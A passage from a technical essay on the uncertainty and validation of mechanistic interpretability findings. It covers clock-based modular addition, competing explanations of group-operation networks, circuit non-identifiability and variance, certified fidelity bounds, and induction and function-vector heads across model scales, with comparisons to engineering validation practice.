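| Worst case found | Gap of 3.09 logits after further ablation |
| Test on the intact network | A second "Mary" cuts the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 |
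| Accuracy required | None stated |

The report should also repeat the comparison with a second kind of ablation and give the two results separately. If they disagree, the researcher can explain what each one measures. A circuit that scores well only under mean ablation may still be a good account of how the network selects between names but a poor account of how it predicts that a name comes next.

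How accurate the circuit needs to be depends on what someone wants to do with it. The circuit has already been good enough for choosing prompts likely to confuse GPT-2 small, and a gap of 0.46 logits hardly matters for that use. Someone who wanted to delete the three name movers to stop the network from naming people would need a much more complete account, because the backup heads would take over and the network would keep 95 percent of its preference for "Mary".

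## Group-arithmetic networks and uncertainty between rival explanations

Small networks that do arithmetic avoid many of the problems with the name-completion circuit, whose score changes with the prompts and the kind of ablation. Researchers can run these networks on every possible input and write the explanation as a formula. Even so, two teams gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of network.

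### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network was shown 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, memorised those first, and much later learned to add the rest. The explanation of how it does so is probably the best-supported circuit finding so far.

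The method resembles telling the time. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two school identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

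The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c). The right answer scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score almost as high, at 0.866. A second clock, on which each hour is 150 degrees, widens the gap. On that clock the right answer again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.866. When the scores from both clocks are added, the right answer has 2 and the best wrong answers have 1.

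Nanda and colleagues' network used five such clocks, and their evidence covers every stage of the calculation. The embeddings, attention and neurons all showed regular waves, and the map from neurons to answers consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each clock. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula built from one clock's waves. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five clocks' frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing every frequency except these five cut the loss by 70 percent.

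This explains the networks they trained, but not necessarily every network that can add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

Clock addition is an example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards are another example. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Two teams trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to output that single shuffle, given any of the 14,400 pairs.

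Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each shuffle a has a matrix ρ(a), and multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network scores each answer c by

score(c) = tr[ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹)]

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c has the same effect as the two shuffles together. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found.

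In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the output scores. One family has a single number for each shuffle, and the other has a four-by-four matrix. The researchers could also recover the four-by-four matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the part of the activity corresponding to the product of these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

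Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of single numbers. In their account, each neuron checks something about where the cards go. Take a neuron that tests whether two shuffles together move the card in slot 5 to slot 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some slot, and the second brings a card from some slot to slot 1. The neuron adds one number for each:

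| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card to this slot | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle takes a card from this slot | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both slots are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron does not fire. If the first shuffle moves the card to slot 2 and the second takes a card from slot 1, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out slot 1 as the card's final position. The neuron also does not fire when the sum is negative, so detecting those cases requires another neuron with the signs reversed. The 25 pairs of starting and finishing slots are enough to identify any shuffle. Mathematicians call a set such as "all shuffles that move card 5 to slot 1" a *coset*, and other neurons use other kinds of cosets.

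Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task. Nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. They also made the neurons fire on negative sums, which should help if a zero output means that the numbers have cancelled. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account didn't predict this, and that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted the coset account equally well.

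### What settled the dispute

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Each neuron's weights come from a single family of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said. Neither property implies the other, but both follow if the matrices rearrange a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each neuron's weights depend on where those points lie along one direction. This third account also describes how the neurons work together, which the first two had left vague.

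To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn them into guarantees of a minimum accuracy, using a kind of proof that is practical only for small networks. They trained 100 new networks, and the coset account yielded no guarantee for any of them. The new account yielded a guarantee of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks, but none for about half. They found that many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the new account in specific ways, so they claim to understand only about half of the networks. Yet all the networks they examined had both properties that the earlier teams reported.

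A guarantee of zero doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the researchers may have converted it into a proof too pessimistically. A more damaging result for the coset account came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the account could not fit. The results went in the same direction as before, which showed that a network without the proposed mechanism could produce them too. The original interventions were therefore poor evidence for cosets.

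Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for continuous public review of interpretability findings. They note that both original papers had passed peer review, and they blame inconsistent methods for making the two accounts hard to compare. More consistent procedures might have helped, but Stander and colleagues had already copied the earlier architecture and task, and the harder problem was finding a test that at least one of the two explanations would fail.

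### Random variation, ignorance and the form of the model

Engineers distinguish uncertainties by their cause and by the part of the simulation they affect. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from random variation, and *epistemic* uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Either kind can affect the numbers that go into a model. Engineers can also be uncertain about the model's *form*, meaning whether its equations are the right ones.

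| Uncertainty | The beam | The shuffle networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Stiffness differs from beam to beam | Training from 50 random starting points produced different sets of matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) |
| Lack of knowledge | Nobody has measured this beam's stiffness | Nobody has checked which matrices this network learned |
| Inputs | How springy is the wall? | What number does this neuron attach to slot 2? |
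| Form of the model | Does the wall give way at all? | Does the network multiply matrices or track cosets? |

Each kind of uncertainty needs a different remedy. Measuring one beam removes the ignorance about that beam, but beams will still vary. Measuring the inputs more precisely does little to correct a wrong equation. If the engineers in the beam example had assumed a rigid wall, measuring the material's stiffness more precisely would only have narrowed their range around the wrong deflection.

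Researchers could run the shuffle networks on all 14,400 pairs, so a score such as accuracy had no sampling error. A confidence interval describes the precision of one explanation's score, and here it would have had zero width. The score would still not have shown whether another explanation fitted equally well.

The form of an explanation can also depend on the tool researchers use to find it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime, and found that the networks used every frequency about equally. This made multiplication look much messier than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from using waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. With waves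 based on these exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network is again doing clock addition, this time on the exponents. Analysing more data with the first set of waves would only have confirmed the messy picture.

### Counting the explanations that fit

The shuffle dispute involved two published explanations, but there may be many more that nobody has thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

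They first ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. Working forward layer by layer, they listed every gate whose true and false values could match a neuron's activity, given how they had read the neurons before it. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

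The second search started from the algorithm. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, and not both" or as "the first is true and the second isn't, or the reverse". For each version, they looked for neurons whose activity could stand for the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if swapping an intermediate value in the algorithm and swapping the matching activity in the network gave the same output every time. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. The network therefore passed this causal test perfectly for two different accounts of what it does.

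Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call these explanations non-identifiable. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell as networks were trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four.

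These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it, although few researchers would consider them rivals. Networks this small also have only four basic inputs, so many different interpretations can fit them. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who claims the problem would disappear should have to show why.

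### How much discovered circuits vary

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They separated the effect of resampling the prompts from the effect of changing the method, such as how it averages scores or which kind of patching it uses. To measure the effect of resampling, they drew 100 new samples with replacement from each set of prompts and ran the whole search on each sample.

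They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Both sources of change produced very different circuits. When they varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they found many different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the rest.

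Some of this instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues used exact patching on every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that a connection's effect varied widely between prompts. Fast estimates add noise, and the final cutoff can turn small changes in score into large changes in which connections are selected. A low overlap may therefore mean only that many connections have scores close to the cutoff. Researchers need to check whether the conclusion changes too, as they do with sparse dictionaries that change with the random seed.

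*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced one part of the problem with a better estimate. Integrated gradients weights the slope at every step equally, while the new method weights each slope by how much the component's activity changes during that step. Suppose a component's activity rises by 0.8 in the first step, where the slope is 1, and by 0.2 in the second, where the slope is 5. Equal weights give 1.0 × (1 + 5)/2 = 3, while the new method gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. On fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found by the new method overlapped at least as much as those found by the old one, and often more.

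Rewording the prompts caused a different kind of change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt in a test of subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost nothing. Collecting more prompts wouldn't remove this difference, because the network seems to handle the templates differently. An average over both templates could describe a circuit that the network uses for neither, just as the average springiness of two walls could give the wrong prediction for a beam fixed to either one.

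They conclude that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Researchers can still make a narrower claim if they state which templates it covers. They are also less worried than Miller and colleagues about the extreme faithfulness scores of some individual prompts. They attribute most of these scores to the measure itself, which divides by the size of the network's own behaviour, and that size can be close to zero.

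### What Certified Interventional Fidelity guarantees

A researcher who watches a score during testing and stops when it looks good will tend to report too high a number. Ordinary confidence intervals don't protect against this, because they assume the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the score.

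The method first requires the researcher to state which prompts and which interventions the claim covers. Every test must produce a score between 0 and 1, and the target is the average over that whole population. With n tests fixed in advance, a standard bound on the error is

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 2,000 tests and a δ of 5 percent, this is about 0.030. If the researcher may stop at any time, the simplest version of the method widens it to 0.070.

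A second version recovers most of the lost precision by treating the tests as a series of bets. To check whether the true average could be 0.90, for example, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that it isn't. If the average really is 0.90, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If that happens, the method rules out 0.90. The interval contains all the values that haven't been ruled out. When scores vary little, bets against wrong values make money faster, so the interval shrinks quickly. In Asiaee's test on GPT-2 small, the interval extended about 0.005 either side after 2,000 tests.

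The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. It gives those results less weight, so the average still describes the population the researchers declared at the start.

Asiaee applied it to circuits for name completion. Each test altered a prompt to remove the information about the right name, then restored the circuit's activity from the original prompt. A score of 1 means the restored activity recovered the network's full preference for the right name. The last two rows show how many tests the betting version needed to certify an average score of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

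| Heads in the circuit | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recovery | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Tests to certify 0.90 | 110 | 118 | 104 | 104 | 102 |
| Tests to certify 0.95 | 840 | 1,545 | 413 | 369 | 357 |

All five circuits pass. A researcher who had tested only one would have had a valid certificate and no reason to suspect that the other four existed. Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimation, not identification. It shows that a score is accurate, but not that the score measures the right thing or that the explanation is the true one.

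The choice of score also matters, because any recovery above 100 percent counts as exactly 1. A circuit with a stronger preference than the network's therefore gets a perfect score. Miller and colleagues found that this circuit had such a preference under one kind of ablation.

The certificate also depends on the declared interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each neuron had a 10 percent chance of having its activity swapped with its activity on another image, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0 percent of the time. When the chance was 50 percent, agreement fell to 68.9 percent. Each result is correct for its own set of tests. In the validation report for the name-completion circuit, this method could supply part of the missing uncertainty, but the choice of ablation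 would still need a separate entry.

### Unstated assumptions behind causal claims

To infer causes from a score, a researcher has to make assumptions about the intervention. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls these *identification assumptions*, a term from economics. Patching, for example, assumes that the new activity doesn't open a pathway the network wouldn't normally use. The paper's main example of a failure is a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, in which patching what seemed to be the right direction in a network's activity changed its behaviour as expected, but so did activating an unrelated direction.

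Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten well-known interpretability papers for such assumptions. None had a section listing them, though six discussed them in part. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept them separate, and both were mainly about how such scores can fail.

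One person coded those ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers adds little. Its two coders found no sections on assumptions, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. They agreed only 57 percent of the time on how much each paper disclosed. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how the coders resolved their disagreements.

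The first audit may also be too harsh on some papers. Wang and colleagues tested an assumption when they searched for missing parts of their name-completion circuit, though they didn't call it an assumption. The audit nevertheless recorded no test that could have counted against the circuit.

The proposal is sensible and requires little effort. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, and list its assumptions. They would also test at least one assumption, or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. An engineer does something similar by writing "the wall may rotate slightly" in the conceptual model, where a colleague can question it. Lin and Liu recognise that the list could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

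### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers argue that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, because an explanation is useful if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this argument in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and cite a dispute over patching. After Makelov and colleagues warned that patching could open dormant pathways, defenders of one patching method answered that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

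Engineers mostly accept this view. The spring at the wall in the beam model may stand for loose bolts, a flexible wall or both, and an engineer who only needs the tip's deflection under the tested loads doesn't have to know which. The difference starts to matter when someone tightens the bolts, which will reduce the deflection if they were loose but hardly change it if the wall was flexible. The two explanations had always predicted different results for tightened bolts, but no earlier test had covered that case.

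So whether rival explanations are a problem depends on what the explanation will be used for. Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the XOR network's output. But someone who wants to disable XOR by cutting one connection needs to know more, because a connection essential to one circuit may be absent from another.

It would also help to know which explanations are different. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Their method, which they tried on transformers, uses this definition to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation. It compares the networks' internal activity and doesn't require anyone to write the interpretation down. A test of this kind could shrink a list of 45,543 readings by grouping those that differ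 only in detail. It should not merge the matrix and coset accounts of the shuffle networks, because a neuron can satisfy either one without the other.

When engineers can't decide between two forms of a model, they can run both and report the range of predictions. Interpretability researchers could do the same with the five certified name-completion circuits, using each to predict the effect of an untried intervention. If the five predictions agree, the choice of circuit doesn't matter for that intervention. If they disagree, the range belongs in the stated uncertainty, and running the intervention on the network would show which circuits to drop.

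## Induction heads and the step from small networks to large ones

The clock explanation of modular addition describes a network that performs only that task. Most interpretability researchers want to explain general-purpose language models, which are far too large to study as thoroughly. Engineers face a similar gap between a laboratory experiment and a finished aircraft. They work up to the aircraft in stages, and their data get worse at each stage.

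### From a laboratory flow to a missile

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics recommends dividing a complicated product into levels and validating the simulation at each one. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, describe the levels and work through an example, a hypersonic cruise missile:

| Level | What engineers test | Example from the missile | Quality of the data |
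|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | Real hardware with all the physics at once | The whole missile | Very limited, with many conditions unmeasured and usually no estimate of uncertainty |
| Subsystem | Real hardware from one part | The metal skin and its heat-resistant coating | Better, but tests are few and cover only the most important conditions |
| Benchmark case | Special hardware that combines two or three kinds of physics | Turbulent air over a surface that wears away in the heat | Most measurements have an uncertainty |
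| Unit problem | A simple shape with one kind of physics | Smooth airflow over a plain body | Very precise, with a full uncertainty analysis |

According to *Twins, pyramids and environments* (Wright, Khatry and colleagues, 2026), aerospace companies run a very large number of tests on materials, fewer on small structured samples, fewer again on components and assemblies, and very few on the complete product. Ideally, they would carry the results and the uncertainty in them from each level to the next.

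A simulation can pass at one level and fail at the next because the parts affect one another. In a missile, for example, vibration in the structure can change where the air over the skin turns turbulent. Heat from the air stresses the metal underneath, and the hot flow interferes with the optical sensor that guides the missile. An experiment on smooth airflow over a plain body includes none of these interactions, however precise it is.

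Oberkampf and Trucano admit that the approach "rests heavily on linear-system thinking". If one load bends a beam by 5 mm and another bends it by 3 mm, both together bend it by 8 mm, as long as the bending stays small. Engineers who understand each load separately therefore understand the pair. The more strongly the parts interact, the less engineers can learn about the upper levels from the lower ones. Nobody has a general method for calculating how much this should reduce their confidence. Even a simple flow can change from steady to unsteady as its speed or scale increases, with no new parts.

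### What an induction head does

Induction heads are a good test of whether findings carry over in interpretability, because researchers have looked for them in networks of many sizes. They are among the heads in the name-completion circuit. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the text so far is "red cup blue pen red":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
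|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | cup | blue | pen | red |
| Previous token, copied here by an earlier head | none | red | cup | blue | pen |

At position 5, the induction head searches the bottom row for the current token, "red". It finds a match at position 2, reads the token there, "cup", and raises the score for "cup" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including tokens that never appeared together in training.

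The rule can also make a network's predictions worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after these heads formed. The network got better at finishing "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

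Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads do more than copy. By matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, the heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large networks. In-context learning means using the text of a prompt to make better predictions, without changing the network's weights. They measured it as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. A difference of 0.4 means that the network typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

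### How the evidence thins out with size

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 networks. The small ones had one to six layers, some with only attention heads and some with MLP layers too. The full-scale series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They graded six lines of evidence separately for each group. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

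| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form just as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Making the heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
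| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Large networks behave like small ones on these measures | No grade | No grade | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In every network with more than one layer, the score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer networks can't form these heads, because an induction head has to use the output of a head in an earlier layer, and their scores never rose much. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer was enough to form them, a one-layer network improved as well.

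The best evidence is missing for the largest networks. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but none on the full-scale series. They saved 200 snapshots of each small network during training and only 14 or 15 of each large one, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there. The redesigned networks had only one or two layers, so the "weak" grade for large networks is an inference from small ones. The researchers also pointed out that other kinds of heads might form in the same window, and that larger networks have room for more of them. "Medium" therefore seems generous for the large networks, although the paper is unusually open about the limits of its evidence.

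### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the missing kind of test on 12 networks with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates. For the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", that summary might be something like "name the capital".

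To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's activity with its average from correctly labelled prompts. A head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. If the probability rises from 10 to 25 percent, the score is 0.15.

Few heads ranked in the top 2 percent on both the induction and function-vector scores. Seven of the networks had none, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 percent of heads. Ablating "induction heads" could therefore hurt performance by removing function vectors. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.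 They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

In networks with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did serious harm, and the difference grew with network size. But in the smallest network the two kinds mattered about equally, so someone who had studied only that network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

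The result also depends on the measure. On Olsson and colleagues' score, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in networks above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as networks grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. One claim is that induction heads help a network predict later tokens in ordinary text, and the other is that function-vector heads help it learn a task from examples, so each needs its own validation.

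One drawback of sparing the function-vector heads is that it also spares any head that does both jobs. Ablating heads in a trained network also can't show whether the network needed induction heads to learn. In the seven Pythia networks, which are open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so induction heads might be a necessary stage in the formation of function-vector heads.

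### Training networks that rarely copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two networks with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens, so training did little to reward copying.

The change reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary network's, and only one of the 128 heads scored above 80 percent on the test for induction, compared with 12 in that network. A third network was trained with the same number of tokens ignored, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary network and 13.3 percent for the copy-suppressed one. So the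 loss of copying came from the choice of ignored tokens, not from the reduced amount of training.

The researchers then gave both main networks 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a capital. The copy-suppressed network averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. When the examples never contained the right answer, the copy-suppressed network scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1 percent. The ordinary network had apparently copied some of its correct answers from the examples.

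This is the best evidence so far that learning a task from examples does not depend on the sudden appearance of many induction heads. It doesn't show that a network could learn this way without any induction heads, since weaker ones remained. The scores are also low in absolute terms. The main comparison uses only one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter networks gave similar results.

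### The answer depends on more than size

Induction heads still matter a lot for tasks close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all of them reduced networks with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences. A network with 3 billion parameters was badly impaired but still did better than chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

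Even in small networks, an account of copying based only on heads is incomplete. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that ablating the top induction head in the 70-million-parameter Pythia network lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The bigger drop doesn't make MLPs the main mechanism, because an MLP block is much larger than a single head.

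The effect of ablating induction heads also depends on how a network is built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three networks based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was ordinary, one started shallow and grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens and applied 36 layers to each input. Ablating induction heads hurt the grown and looped networks more than the ordinary one, both in learning from examples and in predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads remained important in all three. A rule such as "above a billion parameters, induction heads hardly matter for learning from examples" may therefore hold only for networks built in the usual way.

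### Whether the same circuit recurs

The evidence for simple tasks is more encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the name-completion circuit in Pythia networks with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the circuit, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed to that step. The ratio was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer.

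Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter network, one name mover abruptly stopped copying names partway through training, and others took over without obvious loss of performance. Some roles also differed between networks. The smallest network used no duplicate-token heads, and heads that suppress repeated names helped Pythia produce the right name, although similar heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. A finding such as "the network removes the repeated name" is thus more likely to hold throughout training and in other networks than "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name".

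These results don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small networks can already do, and they accept that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. All their networks also had the same design and training data, which could explain the agreement among them.

A similar difference between levels of detail appears within a single network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for different inputs to the same task. By its measure, median reuse was 88.6 percent for whole components but 3.9 percent for individual neurons.

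Tigges and colleagues found that larger networks have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. Such comparisons across sizes can mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between two measures of circuit structure when it pooled five networks of different sizes, but the correlation averaged only 0.01 within individual networks. The pooled correlation was high because network size drove both measures.

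### Which levels have evidence

Interpretability researchers have no agreed version of the engineers' levels, so any sorting is a matter of judgement and depends on which system is being explained. Oberkampf and Trucano note that the same experiment can belong to different levels for different products. For someone who wants to explain only GPT-2 small, the name-completion circuit is a subsystem. In the table, the complete system is a current commercial chatbot, so GPT-2 small is a simplified test piece.

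| Level | Counterpart in interpretability | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unit problem | One mechanism in a tiny or purpose-built network | Well filled: modular addition, Tracr programs, induction heads in two-layer attention-only networks |
| Benchmark case | Several kinds of parts interacting in a small or research-only network | Fairly well filled, with disputed scores: name completion in GPT-2 small, weight-sparse networks, copy-suppressed training |
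| Subsystem | One behaviour inside a network of the kind people use | Thin: function-vector heads in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Complete system | All the parts together, across ordinary use | Nearly empty, apart from a few audits of whole networks |

The *Case Studies* of the Mechanistic Validity project, which grades published claims, show a similar pattern. They rate the modular addition finding "validated", but only within its scope. Induction heads come next, as the best-supported mechanism in real networks, and the name-completion circuit is one grade below them. The high grade for induction heads applies to copying, not to Olsson and colleagues' broader claim about in-context learning.

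Data quality falls in the step from small networks to large ones for different reasons than in engineering. A missile in flight carries few sensors, while a researcher with access to a large network can still record every activation exactly. But the researcher can't try every input, the way Nanda and colleagues could with addition, and exact patching becomes slow. People also use large networks for so many things that no set of prompts covers them all.

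### Experiments that would connect the levels

More unit problems would do little to fill the upper levels. The most useful experiments would test whether researchers who understand two parts separately can predict what the parts do together. A simple measure is the interaction between two ablations:

interaction = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

where D is the drop in accuracy. Suppose, in an invented example, that ablating group A costs 4 points, ablating group B costs 20, and ablating both costs 45. The interaction is 21 points, which suggests that each group partly covers for the other. If each costs 20 points alone and both together also cost 20, the interaction is −20, as it would be if B only passed on what A produced. Either result is fine for an explanation that predicted it. An explanation of two separate parts fails if it says nothing about the interaction and the interaction turns out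 to be large.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) comes closest to this kind of test. The task is to complete patterns of arbitrary words, such as "A B A". In the language model Gemma 2-2B, one group of heads works out the pattern and a later group retrieves the right word. Without any examples in the prompt, the network followed the "A B A" rule 1 percent of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86 percent. With the retrieval heads ablated, the same vector raised it to only 13 percent, so most of the vector's effect depends on heads that a description of the vector would leave out.

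Ablating the earlier group instead reduced the 86 percent to 65 percent. For the rule "A B B", the same ablation made no difference. If interactions change between two similar rules, researchers can't measure them for one rule and assume they hold for others. Wessel also had to add the vector at 25 times its original strength, which may have put the network in an unusual state, although random vectors of the same size did not help.

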